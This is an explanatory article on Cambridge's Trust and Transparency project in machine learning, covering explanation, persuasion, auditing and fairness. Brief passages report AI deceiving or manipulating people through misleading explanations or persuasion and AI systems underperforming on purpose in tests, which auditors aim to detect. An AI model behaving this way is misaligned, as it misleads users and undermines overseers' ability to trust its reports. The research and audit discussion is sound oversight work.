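# The Leverhulme Centre's Trust and Transparency project in machine learning, 2016 to 2026

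## The 2016 project, its aims and its ties to the Alan Turing Institute

Trust and Transparency was one of the first research projects of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), an interdisciplinary centre at the University of Cambridge that studies artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for society. The project studied how people can understand machine learning systems and know when to rely on them. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples. Adrian Weller, a Cambridge machine learning researcher who had earlier worked in finance, led the project from the start. Much of the work is also based at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, where Weller has held posts alongside his Cambridge ones.

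CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking. It brought together Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, and planned to begin with seven projects over three years, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. The Leverhulme Trust funded it with a ten-year grant of £10 million, as the philosopher Huw Price, the centre's academic director, explains in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Some projects were technical, while others dealt with democracy, autonomous weapons or the stories people tell about AI.

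### Why trust had become a question

In May 2016 Joshua Brown died when a tractor-trailer crossed the road in front of his Tesla, which was on autopilot. Neither he nor the car's sensors seem to have detected the truck's white side against a bright sky. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), published the day after CFI's launch, opens with this crash. It also cites Tesla's own figures, according to which this was the first known death in more than 130 million miles on autopilot, while the United States as a whole had one road death every 94 million miles. One death is too few to establish a rate, and a driver could not have learned from even a reliable average in which conditions the sensors were likely to fail.

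Machine learning systems were already used to find faces in camera images and choose advertisements, where mistakes do little harm. By 2016 they were moving into medical diagnosis, finance and driving. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering and CFI's deputy director, told the University of Cambridge that trust would be less of an issue if the processes behind decisions were more transparent. He also wanted machines to report when their answers are uncertain. One way to do this is to add a calibration stage, which checks how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two years earlier, his group had launched the Automatic Statistician, which looks for patterns in a dataset and writes a readable report on what it found and how certain the findings are. A feature in *Nature* that same month, *Can we open the black box of AI?* (2016), argued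 that scientists need to understand how machines learn before trusting them.

### Models, black boxes and some terms

Machine learning lets computers "learn directly from examples, data, and experience", in the words of the Royal Society's *Machine learning*. The part that learns is a model, a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers. To build a model that assesses loan applications, engineers collect past applications and the outcome of each loan. They run the applications through the formula, compare its outputs with the known outcomes, and adjust the numbers to reduce the errors. After enough rounds, the model makes useful predictions about new applications. Nobody writes a rule such as "refuse people whose debts exceed half their income". Any rule the model follows is spread across its numbers, and a large neural network has millions or billions of them.

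People call a trained model a black box because even an engineer with full access, who can read every number in it, may still be unable to tell a refused applicant why they were refused. Secrecy can make this problem worse, but it is not the underlying cause. Weller said in 2016 that the processes of such systems "do not clearly map to rational decision-making pathways".

Transparency, explanation and interpretability are different things, though writers on the subject often use the terms interchangeably. Transparency means giving people relevant information about how a system works or how it reached a decision. Umang Bhatt, a frequent co-author of Weller's, defines it similarly in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A bank is transparent when it tells applicants that a model scored them and which information the model used. An explanation is an understandable account of why the model behaves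 as it does, either in general or in one case, for example that an application failed because the credit history was short. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the model reaches its outputs.

How easy a model is to understand is a matter of degree. In a public lecture in 2018, Weller showed the audience a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an instruction, and asked them to follow it and carry out the instruction. Some of them did the wrong thing, even though researchers usually count decision trees as easy to understand.

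Explanations can also be clear and still mislead. In *Challenges for Transparency* (2017), Weller therefore asks for faithful explanations, which accurately convey what the system does and hide no important details. He compares this to the courtroom promise to tell the whole truth, and concedes that nobody has a precise test for faithfulness.

### The three strands

The University of Cambridge's project description, *AI trust & transparency with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, divides the work into transparency, reliability and trustworthiness.

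The transparency strand aimed to make the reasons for a black-box system's predictions or decisions interpretable. This was especially hard for neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that reach a solution by repeated variation and selection).

Reliability is a concern because people use machine learning models in conditions different from those in which engineers trained them. The project's first idea for addressing this was to use methods of learning and inference that produce proofs of their own accuracy. The idea is modelled on formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program meets its specification instead of only testing it. Weller was well placed for this work because his doctorate was on inference in probabilistic models, and in several papers from 2016 he studied when a fast approximate method is certain to return the exact answer.

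A proof, however, holds only if its assumptions do. The strand's second idea is useful when they fail. The system would monitor its surroundings, detect when conditions are no longer those in which it works well, then raise an alert and switch to a fallback mode. Weller wanted AI systems in general to do this, and the 2016 Cambridge article gives the example of a driverless car that hands control to a person on a foggy night in heavy traffic.

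The trustworthiness strand came from psychology. Studies of people suggest that empathetic trust may depend on a theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. A machine with that ability might collaborate better with people, but it might also be better at deceiving and manipulating them, a risk noted in the project's description. CFI planned to explore the problem with psychologists and with two of its other projects, "Agents and Persons" and "Kinds of Intelligence".

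Fairness, which is not one of the project's strands, came in through Weller's own research. In December 2016, two months after the launch, he and three colleagues presented a paper on process fairness, which judges a decision by the information that goes into it as well as by its outcome. The paper won an award named after CFI and the law firm Clifford Chance, according to Weller's web page, *Adrian Weller*. In February 2018, the University of Cambridge's *In tech we trust?* (2018) opened with fairness, trust and transparency together, but still listed transparency, reliability and trustworthiness as the core of his work.

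### Trust and trustworthiness

Weller set out the whole argument for a general audience on 26 September 2018, in the *Elson Ethics Lecture* (2018) at St George's Chapel, Windsor. He said that trusting something means making oneself vulnerable, so people need reliable evidence of trustworthiness, the qualities that would justify their trust. The trust they happen to feel is a poor guide. He took the distinction between trust and trustworthiness from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who looks for competence, honesty and reliability in people. The statistician David Spiegelhalter also drew on O'Neill in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), where he argued that organisations should not aim to increase trust. A company could increase trust through a good advertising campaign without changing its product.

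Of O'Neill's three qualities, competence and reliability more or less apply to software, but honesty is harder to attribute to a formula that scores loan applications. Part of Weller's answer is that responsibility always stays with the person who put the tool into use, who must answer for what goes wrong. He also asked for reliable performance, fairness, appropriate influence, privacy and transparency from the systems themselves. He used "influence" to mean mainly the recommendations and targeted advertisements that companies tune to win clicks, regardless of the long-term interests of the people who see them. Appropriate influence and transparency together probably cover most of what honesty covers in a person.

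His examples of unreliability came from the image recognition of the time. One system correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 58 per cent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that no person would notice, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Another system mistook a stop sign for a 45 speed limit sign because of strips of black and white tape stuck on it, and recognised it only when the car was too close to stop. The panda case is more instructive for anyone deciding when to trust a model, because the system's confidence rose sharply when its answer became wrong.

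Weller claimed that well-founded trust can emerge if developers provide these measures. This is more careful than Ghahramani's 2016 remark, because Weller treated transparency as one of five measures, sometimes only a means to safety or fairness, and harmful in some settings. The claim is also incomplete, as he more or less admitted, because the measures often conflict and he gave no rule in the lecture for weighing them. He thought that society should decide how to weigh them, with technical researchers showing what is possible.

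The name of the project's third strand fits awkwardly with O'Neill's distinction. A machine that infers people's beliefs and goals may well be easier to trust, but that ability does not in itself make it more trustworthy.

### Weller's posts and the Turing Institute

At Windsor, Weller said of his five measures that "we're pursuing all these areas at the Turing Institute". By then, the CFI project and the Institute's work had become hard to tell apart. On 26 October 2016, his research group announced that he was an executive fellow of CFI and was leading Trust and Transparency (University of Cambridge, *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future*, 2016). *Challenges for Transparency*, from August 2017, lists Cambridge's engineering department, the Turing Institute and CFI as affiliations. By February 2018, he was also a Turing Fellow, and the university described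 the project as his work at both CFI and the Institute. Many of the events he helped to organise took place at the Institute, including a workshop on interpretability in 2017 and a series on data protection and fairness in 2021 and 2022, held with the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator.

Online biographies disagree about Weller's later posts. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Adrian Weller* lists him as the Institute's Programme Director for AI. So does a biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), but it lists a paper as due out on 14 February 2024 and has probably not been updated since about then. Weller's own page, dated 15 July 2026, lists that directorship as a former post. It gives his current posts as head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Institute and, at CFI, Director of Research and Programme Director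 for Trust and Society.

He also holds a Turing AI Fellowship, which his page still listed in July 2026. The Institute and a government department are partners in the fellowship scheme, but the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council runs it for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, as UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows* explains. His fellowship's three measures are fairness, interpretability and robustness, and its applications are criminal justice and healthcare, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows*. The agenda had changed considerably since 2016, with fairness added and theory of mind dropped.

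### Where the two institutions stand in 2026

CFI seems to have made the project part of a broader effort. Its biography of Weller, the director of Trust and Society, lists the original project alongside another on AI and religious communities. If the ten-year Leverhulme grant began at the launch, it ended in October 2026.

In 2025 Weller and his co-authors published a pilot scheme for certifying AI systems in finance and a repository of AI systems in use and the mechanisms that govern them. None of the seven conference papers he lists for 2026 has fairness or explanation in its title. Their subjects include more efficient training of language models, causal inference and robot planning. Former members of his group, such as Bhatt and Miri Zilka, who now hold faculty posts at Cambridge, have taken over some of the older agenda.

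The Turing Institute has changed much more. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that defence and national security should be a core part of its work, in a letter quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025). The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned some months later. The Institute agreed to do more defence work and said it would continue its work on environment and health. At a staff meeting after the resignation, its leaders allegedly said that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The programme that the Institute announced in October 2025 had three areas: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*).

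The funder then pressed the Institute to narrow its focus further. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (2026) reported in April that an independent review had found clear scientific excellence at the Institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". Reviewers recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and UKRI wanted a plan by September, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that by 30 November reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money.

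Neither the October programme nor the review's recommendations make trustworthy AI an aim in its own right, though it remains a condition of other work at the Institute. In January 2026, Knack, Shute and Ashurst examined what holds back the supply of and demand for AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are fit for use, in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. Carolyn Ashurst had earlier written with Weller on fairness. Assurance for defence fits the reliability strand of the 2016 project rather well, but it is less clear that it leaves room for the refused borrower or convicted defendant who wants an explanation good enough to challenge.

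## Transparency: whom it serves and when it does harm

Information helps whoever can use it, and that is not always the person who receives it. In *Challenges for Transparency*, which he later renamed *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*, Weller therefore separates the audience of an explanation, who receives it, from its beneficiary, whose interests it serves. He also distinguishes developers, who build a system, from deployers, who own and release it, and from users. He lists eight possible purposes of transparency.

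| | Purpose | Audience | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See what works badly in a system and fix it | Developer | Developer, and later users |
| 2 | Get a sense of what the system does, predict its behaviour in new circumstances and build trust | User | User |
| 3 | Become comfortable with the system's strengths and limits | The public | The public |
| 4 | Understand one decision, check it and challenge it | The user it affects | The same user |
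| 5 | Trace a decision in detail, for example after a crash, and settle who is liable | An expert, perhaps a regulator | People harmed, and the public |
| 6 | Monitor and test the system against safety standards | Testers | The public |
| 7 | Feel comfortable enough with a decision to keep using the system | User | Deployer |
| 8 | Take some action, such as buying a recommended product | User | Deployer |

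Weller names both parties only for the last two purposes. The other entries follow from his descriptions, and he counts those six purposes as broadly good for society provided that the explanations are faithful. He doesn't argue for this condition at length, but he needs it because a false explanation can be worse than none when people act on it. A developer who is given the wrong explanation for an error will repair the wrong part. A borrower who hears the wrong reason for a refusal may spend months correcting a record that made no difference.

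With purposes 7 and 8, the deployer gains whether or not the user learns anything. Weller argues that faithfulness is not enough of a safeguard here, because the deployer can choose whichever of many faithful explanations suits it. Suppose a lender refuses an application because of a short credit history and a high card balance, either of which would have been enough. It could truthfully mention only the balance and then offer a loan to pay it off. The example also shows a weakness in Weller's definition, which requires a faithful explanation to hide nothing important. Someone has to decide what is important, and in practice that is often the deployer.

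The line between the two groups is less sharp than it appears in the table. Public comfort with a technology (purpose 3) also benefits the companies that sell it, and a patient who keeps using an accurate diagnostic tool (purpose 7) may gain more than its deployer does. Whether the comfort comes from accurate information probably matters more than who benefits from it.

### Empty reasons and persuasive ones

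Weller cites an experiment at a library photocopier as evidence that an explanation can get people to comply without informing them. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask to go ahead of people who were about to make copies. When the experimenter gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed, compared with 93 per cent for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and 94 per cent for a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). Weller worries that those who deploy machine learning systems might soothe users with similarly empty explanations.

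Those figures cover only small favours, where the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. If the experimenter had more, 24 per cent agreed when given no reason, 24 per cent when given the empty reason and 42 per cent when given the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to small requests by habit and start to think when a request inconveniences them. Weller leaves out the results for larger requests, although a loan refusal or parole decision affects people far more than a short wait does.

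Even the result for small favours is shaky, since each of those groups had only 15 or 16 people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the data for small and large favours and found that the empty reason raised compliance from 37.5 to 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 11 points. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, did not reproduce the original result in further experiments at copying machines, though her wording differed. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason.

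Tests with AI systems have given mixed results. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, but with around ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and people distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some saw bogus explanations of an AI's prediction, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked.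 People mostly kept to their own intuitions.

One study reviewed in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) may help to explain the mixed results. It found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. Perhaps the photocopier effect, so far as it exists, comes mostly from politeness towards other people.

Explanations with plausible content are a more serious danger. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did (*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*). *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a single answer found an unfaithful explanation as trustworthy as a genuine one. It also cites Kim and colleagues,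 who found that explanations made users rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones.

The best evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

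The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell when a partner's claims were false.

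Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading offers little protection when the aim is a purchase, which takes only a minute. These systems were arguing for policies or a charity, not explaining their own decisions, so the evidence bears on purpose 8 only indirectly. It does suggest that Weller was right to worry about manipulation but chose the wrong example, since a deployer has more to gain from making many specific claims than from an empty "because".

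### The hidden road

All of these cases involve someone with a motive to mislead. Weller also describes a case in which nobody is deceived, but giving everyone true information leaves them all worse off. It is a version of Braess's paradox, a result about traffic networks, and he takes the numbers from the mathematician Frank Kelly.

Six cars must travel from s to t, by way of either u or v. The delay on each road depends on x, the number of cars using it:

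- s to u, and v to t: 10x
- u to t, and s to v: x + 50
- u to v, a road that nobody knows about at first: x + 10

Three cars go each way, and every driver has a delay of 10 × 3 + (3 + 50) = 83. Nobody can do better by switching, because a fourth car on either route would take 94.

Now every driver learns of the road from u to v. One of the three who go through u tries it, driving from s to u to v to t. Her delay is 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But she is now the fourth car on the road from v to t, so the delay for the three drivers already using it rises from 83 to 93. One of them switches to her route, which takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 with two cars on the road from u to v. Two cars now use each of the three possible routes, and each route takes 92. Any driver who switched alone would do worse, so they all keep to their routes, although all six would be better off if none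 of them knew about the road.

In a variant, roadworks add 30 units to the delay on the hidden road with a probability of one half. If drivers know only this probability, they expect a delay of x + 25 there and avoid it, and their journeys take 83 units. If they know each day whether the roadworks are under way, their journeys take 83 units on days with roadworks and 92 on days without, an average of 87.5. Accurate daily information therefore adds an average of 4.5 units to each driver's journey.

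The result assumes that each driver cares only about her own delay, that each car slows down the others, and that no authority can close the road or charge for it. It also depends on the numbers. If the crossing were slow enough, nobody would use it and it would do no harm. The harm comes as much from the missing toll as from the information, because a toll worth slightly more than 2 units of delay would have put off the first driver, and everyone could then have known about the road without harm.

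Few explanations of AI decisions meet these conditions. When a borrower learns why a bank refused her, other borrowers are no worse off. Competition for a fixed number of jobs comes closer. If all applicants learn which phrases raise their scores in a screening model, they will all rewrite their applications, no more of them will get jobs, and the employer will lose a useful signal. The road network example disproves the general claim that more true information always leads to a better outcome, but it doesn't show how often the claim fails, and Weller gives no estimate.

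### A safe car that nobody understands

Weller argues that the many people who say driverless cars must be transparent before they go on the road mostly want safety, and that engineers might save more lives by working on safety directly than by trying to understand every detail of a car. He would accept a car without full transparency if it passed tests like those for aircraft autopilots and had extremely few accidents.

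This comparison assumes that we know which car is safer, which may be hard to establish without understanding how the cars work. In an example from the same paper, an image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies in its test pictures. An explanation then showed that it might be relying on snow in the background, in which case it would probably fail on a wolf standing on grass. More test pictures of the same kind would not have revealed this problem.

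A good accident record is strong evidence, but it takes a long time to build up. After the 2016 crash, Tesla cited an American average of one death every 94 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a car does better than that, we would need roughly 280 million miles without a death, and after a major software update it would be unclear how many of those miles still counted.

The comparison with aircraft also supports Weller less than it first seems to. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) attribute aviation's safety record to a combination of safeguards, including advance approval of designs and compulsory incident reporting. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify itself. They also expect AI systems to become more likely to underperform on purpose in tests, which is partly why they want auditors to look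 inside models.

Weller's argument works against people who value transparency for its own sake, but it does not show that testing can replace understanding. He does not quite claim this, since he describes transparency as an imperfect proxy for properties such as reliability. How well people need to understand a system probably depends on how closely its tests resemble the conditions of use.

### Disclosure to auditors

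Even when someone needs to understand a system, the explanation need not be public. Weller discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that American judges use to help predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. He thinks a prisoner should at least be able to understand and challenge the prediction. Publishing all the code and data, however, would help people game the system, expose private information about the people in the data, and give companies less reason to develop such software. People might learn very little from the code or the data alone. He suggests sharing private information only with a partner who is already trusted, which reverses the usual idea that transparency comes before trust.

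An independent auditor could be such a partner. Miles Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because many of the relevant details are properly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that outside auditors inspect this material, check companies' claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, founded the institute Averi to develop standards for such audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Weller is one of the proposal's 48 authors, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

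The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off, and accept much of what the company tells them without verifying it. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They count the independent evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits of this kind.

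They recommend that the leading companies undergo the next level, which takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors would see training logs, some of the training data, and records of computing use and past incidents. They would also interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. The two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when the proposal came out. They would add full access to the models and eventually unannounced inspections, so that auditors could detect deliberate deception.

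Auditors could address each of Weller's three worries. To protect trade secrets and private data, they could work on the company's premises, on monitored devices or under strict confidentiality agreements. To prevent gaming, they would run their tests where the company can't watch, so that it can't train its models to pass them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

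In Weller's terms, the auditor is the audience and the public is the beneficiary, but the company under audit usually pays. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. At the higher levels, they want someone other than the audited company to pay, and they want a public body to oversee the auditors. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, had already warned that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. The four levels partly address her concern, because each comes with a list of what it cannot detect.

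Illinois has since made audits compulsory through SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, the audit requirement will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some industry groups opposed the requirement, according to FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

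The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower than the proposal. Auditors check whether a developer has published the required safety framework and reports and has followed its framework. The developer writes the framework, so a company could pass by following a modest one. The framework has to address only catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the law would not cover a tool like COMPAS at all.

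Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

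## Fairness: measures, public judgement and private data

An auditor checking whether a lending model is fair must first decide what to measure. Most measures compare groups of people who differ in a sensitive feature, such as race, sex or age. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) defines several of these measures, including the two most common.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of good outcomes across groups. If a bank approves 60 per cent of older applicants, it must approve 60 per cent of young ones. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among the people who deserve the good outcome, which for a loan usually means those who would repay it. In symbols, ŷ = 1 means that the bank approves the loan, and y = 1 that the applicant would repay it:

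- Demographic parity: P(ŷ = 1 | young) = P(ŷ = 1 | older)
- Equal opportunity: P(ŷ = 1 | young, y = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | older, y = 1)

Equal opportunity and equal approval rates conflict when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 young applicants would repay, and 80 of 100 older ones. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only those people, which would satisfy equal opportunity but give approval rates of 50 and 80 per cent. To satisfy both measures, it would have to approve would-be defaulters at different rates in the two groups. For example, it could approve 80 per cent of the creditworthy applicants in each group, 48 per cent of the young defaulters and none of the older ones, for 64 approvals in each group.

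People also expect approved applicants to be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the lender approves 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants and 20 per cent of the rest, whatever their age. It approves 50 young people, of whom 40 repay (80 per cent), and 68 older people, of whom 64 repay (94 per cent). Equal error rates therefore mean that approved applicants' chance of repaying differs between groups, unless the groups repay at the same overall rate or the model never approves a defaulter.

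COMPAS, the tool that helps American judges predict reoffending, became the best-known case of this conflict. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and both claims can be true at once. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework* (Yaghini, Krause and Heidari, 2021) says that it is far from settled which measure, if any, suits such predictions, and that every measure contains a moral assumption. Comparing error rates among people who did and did not reoffend, for example, assumes that later conduct shows what a defendant deserved. Some people might also want a judge to consider age or family responsibilities.

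### Leaving the sensitive feature out

The simplest remedy, withholding the sensitive feature from the model, often fails. Suppose a lender ignores age but requires five years at one address, and 20 per cent of creditworthy young applicants qualify, compared with 90 per cent of creditworthy older ones. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, and a lender that never recorded ages cannot detect it. With more features, a model can often reconstruct the missing one quite accurately, as Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) point out in *Blind Justice*.

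For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the recommendations that the vendor pymetrics made on about 4.2 million job applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and a model for each job compared their play with that of current employees. The games contained no overt demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

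American regulators look for "adverse impact", where a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 individual positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that a tool may look fair on average even if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The four-fifths rule is a loose form of demographic parity, so these figures do not show whether equally suitable people fared differently. Only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race.

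Leaving a feature out can also make a model's predictions wrong for whole groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online platform whose model excluded race and gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but it would also mean charging people with identical finances different prices because of their race or gender. Black borrowers would presumably pay more.

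### What people think a decision may use

Many people would reject that corrected model however accurate it was, because they think a lender should not use race. Process fairness accounts for this objection because it also covers the information used to make a decision. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 576 people in the United States about which information they find acceptable. One sample was 196 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and the other was 380 people who roughly matched the census. Weller was a co-author, and some of his funding came through CFI.

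Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, use a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then rated how fair it was to use each of ten COMPAS inputs, on a seven-point scale. The table gives the results for the smaller sample, leaving out neutral answers.

| Input | Fair (%) | Unfair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95 | 3 |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94 | 3 |
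| Substance abuse | 68 | 24 |
| Stability of job and living situation | 62 | 29 |
| Personality | 46 | 44 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40 | 51 |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30 | 64 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26 | 67 |
| Social life and free time | 23 | 70 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21 | 71 |

Majorities thought five of the ten inputs unfair, although none of them is race or sex and discrimination law does not restrict their use.

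Respondents also rated each input on eight properties. Six were whether it was reliable, relevant or private, whether a person could choose to change it, whether it could cause a breach of bail, and whether using it could create a vicious cycle. The other two were whether using it could harm legally protected groups and whether membership of such a group could cause it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a simple model, which gives each property a fixed weight, to predict from these ratings whether someone would call an input fair. On answers held back from training, the model was right 88 per cent of the time in the smaller sample and 87 per cent in the larger one. Always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57 per cent of the time in the smaller sample. Relevance had by far the most weight, while the two properties concerning protected groups made no significant difference.

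Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people seem to share much of their moral reasoning, since one set of weights predicts most people's judgements. People differ in how they rate the properties, especially the causal ones, such as whether an input leads to breaches of bail or results from belonging to a protected group. Better data on these factual questions might therefore bring their judgements of fairness closer together.

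This inference is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest, mainly because relevance is partly a moral question. Someone who believes that judges should hold people responsible only for their own acts may call the arrest of a defendant's friend irrelevant while accepting that it predicts reoffending, and this moral disagreement is then counted in the model as a factual one. People may also decide that an input is unfair and then rate its properties to match. A separate pilot survey asked about the properties without mentioning fairness, and the ratings were much the same. The fairness question therefore probably did little to distort the ratings, but people's moral views may still have shaped how they saw the facts.

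The evidence also comes from one scenario in one country, and from what people say about a program that is not judging them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expect the weights to differ between cultures. Even a perfect survey would show only what people think is fair, which is not always what is fair. Yaghini and colleagues warn against settling moral dilemmas by average opinion. When they asked online workers which of two defendants deserved more leniency, the workers considered race and gender as well as age and criminal history.

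Process fairness also cannot replace measures of outcomes. In the smaller sample, 62 per cent thought it fair to use the stability of a defendant's job and living situation, but that input is similar to the address rule that excluded eight of ten creditworthy young borrowers.

### Rules that each group would choose

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, ask instead what each group would choose for itself. The team, which included Weller, took the idea from economists' work on dividing goods, where a division is free of envy if nobody would rather have someone else's share. They measure a group's benefit from a rule by the proportion of the group that gets the good outcome, and they propose two conditions:

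- Preferred treatment: each group benefits at least as much from its own rule as it would from another group's rule.
- Preferred impact: each group benefits at least as much as it would under a chosen rule that gives all groups equal benefits.

A lender could, for instance, judge older applicants by their years at one address and younger ones by their record of paying rent. Both groups might get more loans than under a single rule, and the lender might make fewer mistakes. In a test on 20,000 artificial cases, separate rules with no fairness condition were right 87 per cent of the time, and a single rule with equal benefits only 57 per cent. Rules that met preferred impact reached 76 per cent, and rules that met preferred treatment 87 per cent. On three real datasets, including one from COMPAS, either condition alone again reduced accuracy less than parity did. Imposing both at once was slightly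 less accurate than parity on one of the three.

Preferred treatment reduces accuracy so little partly because it is a weak requirement. In the artificial data, 20 per cent of one group and 84 per cent of the other got the good outcome. This counts as fair because only 17 per cent of the worse-off group would have got it under the other group's rule. Any single rule for everyone, including the five-year address rule, also meets the requirement, because there is no other group's rule to prefer.

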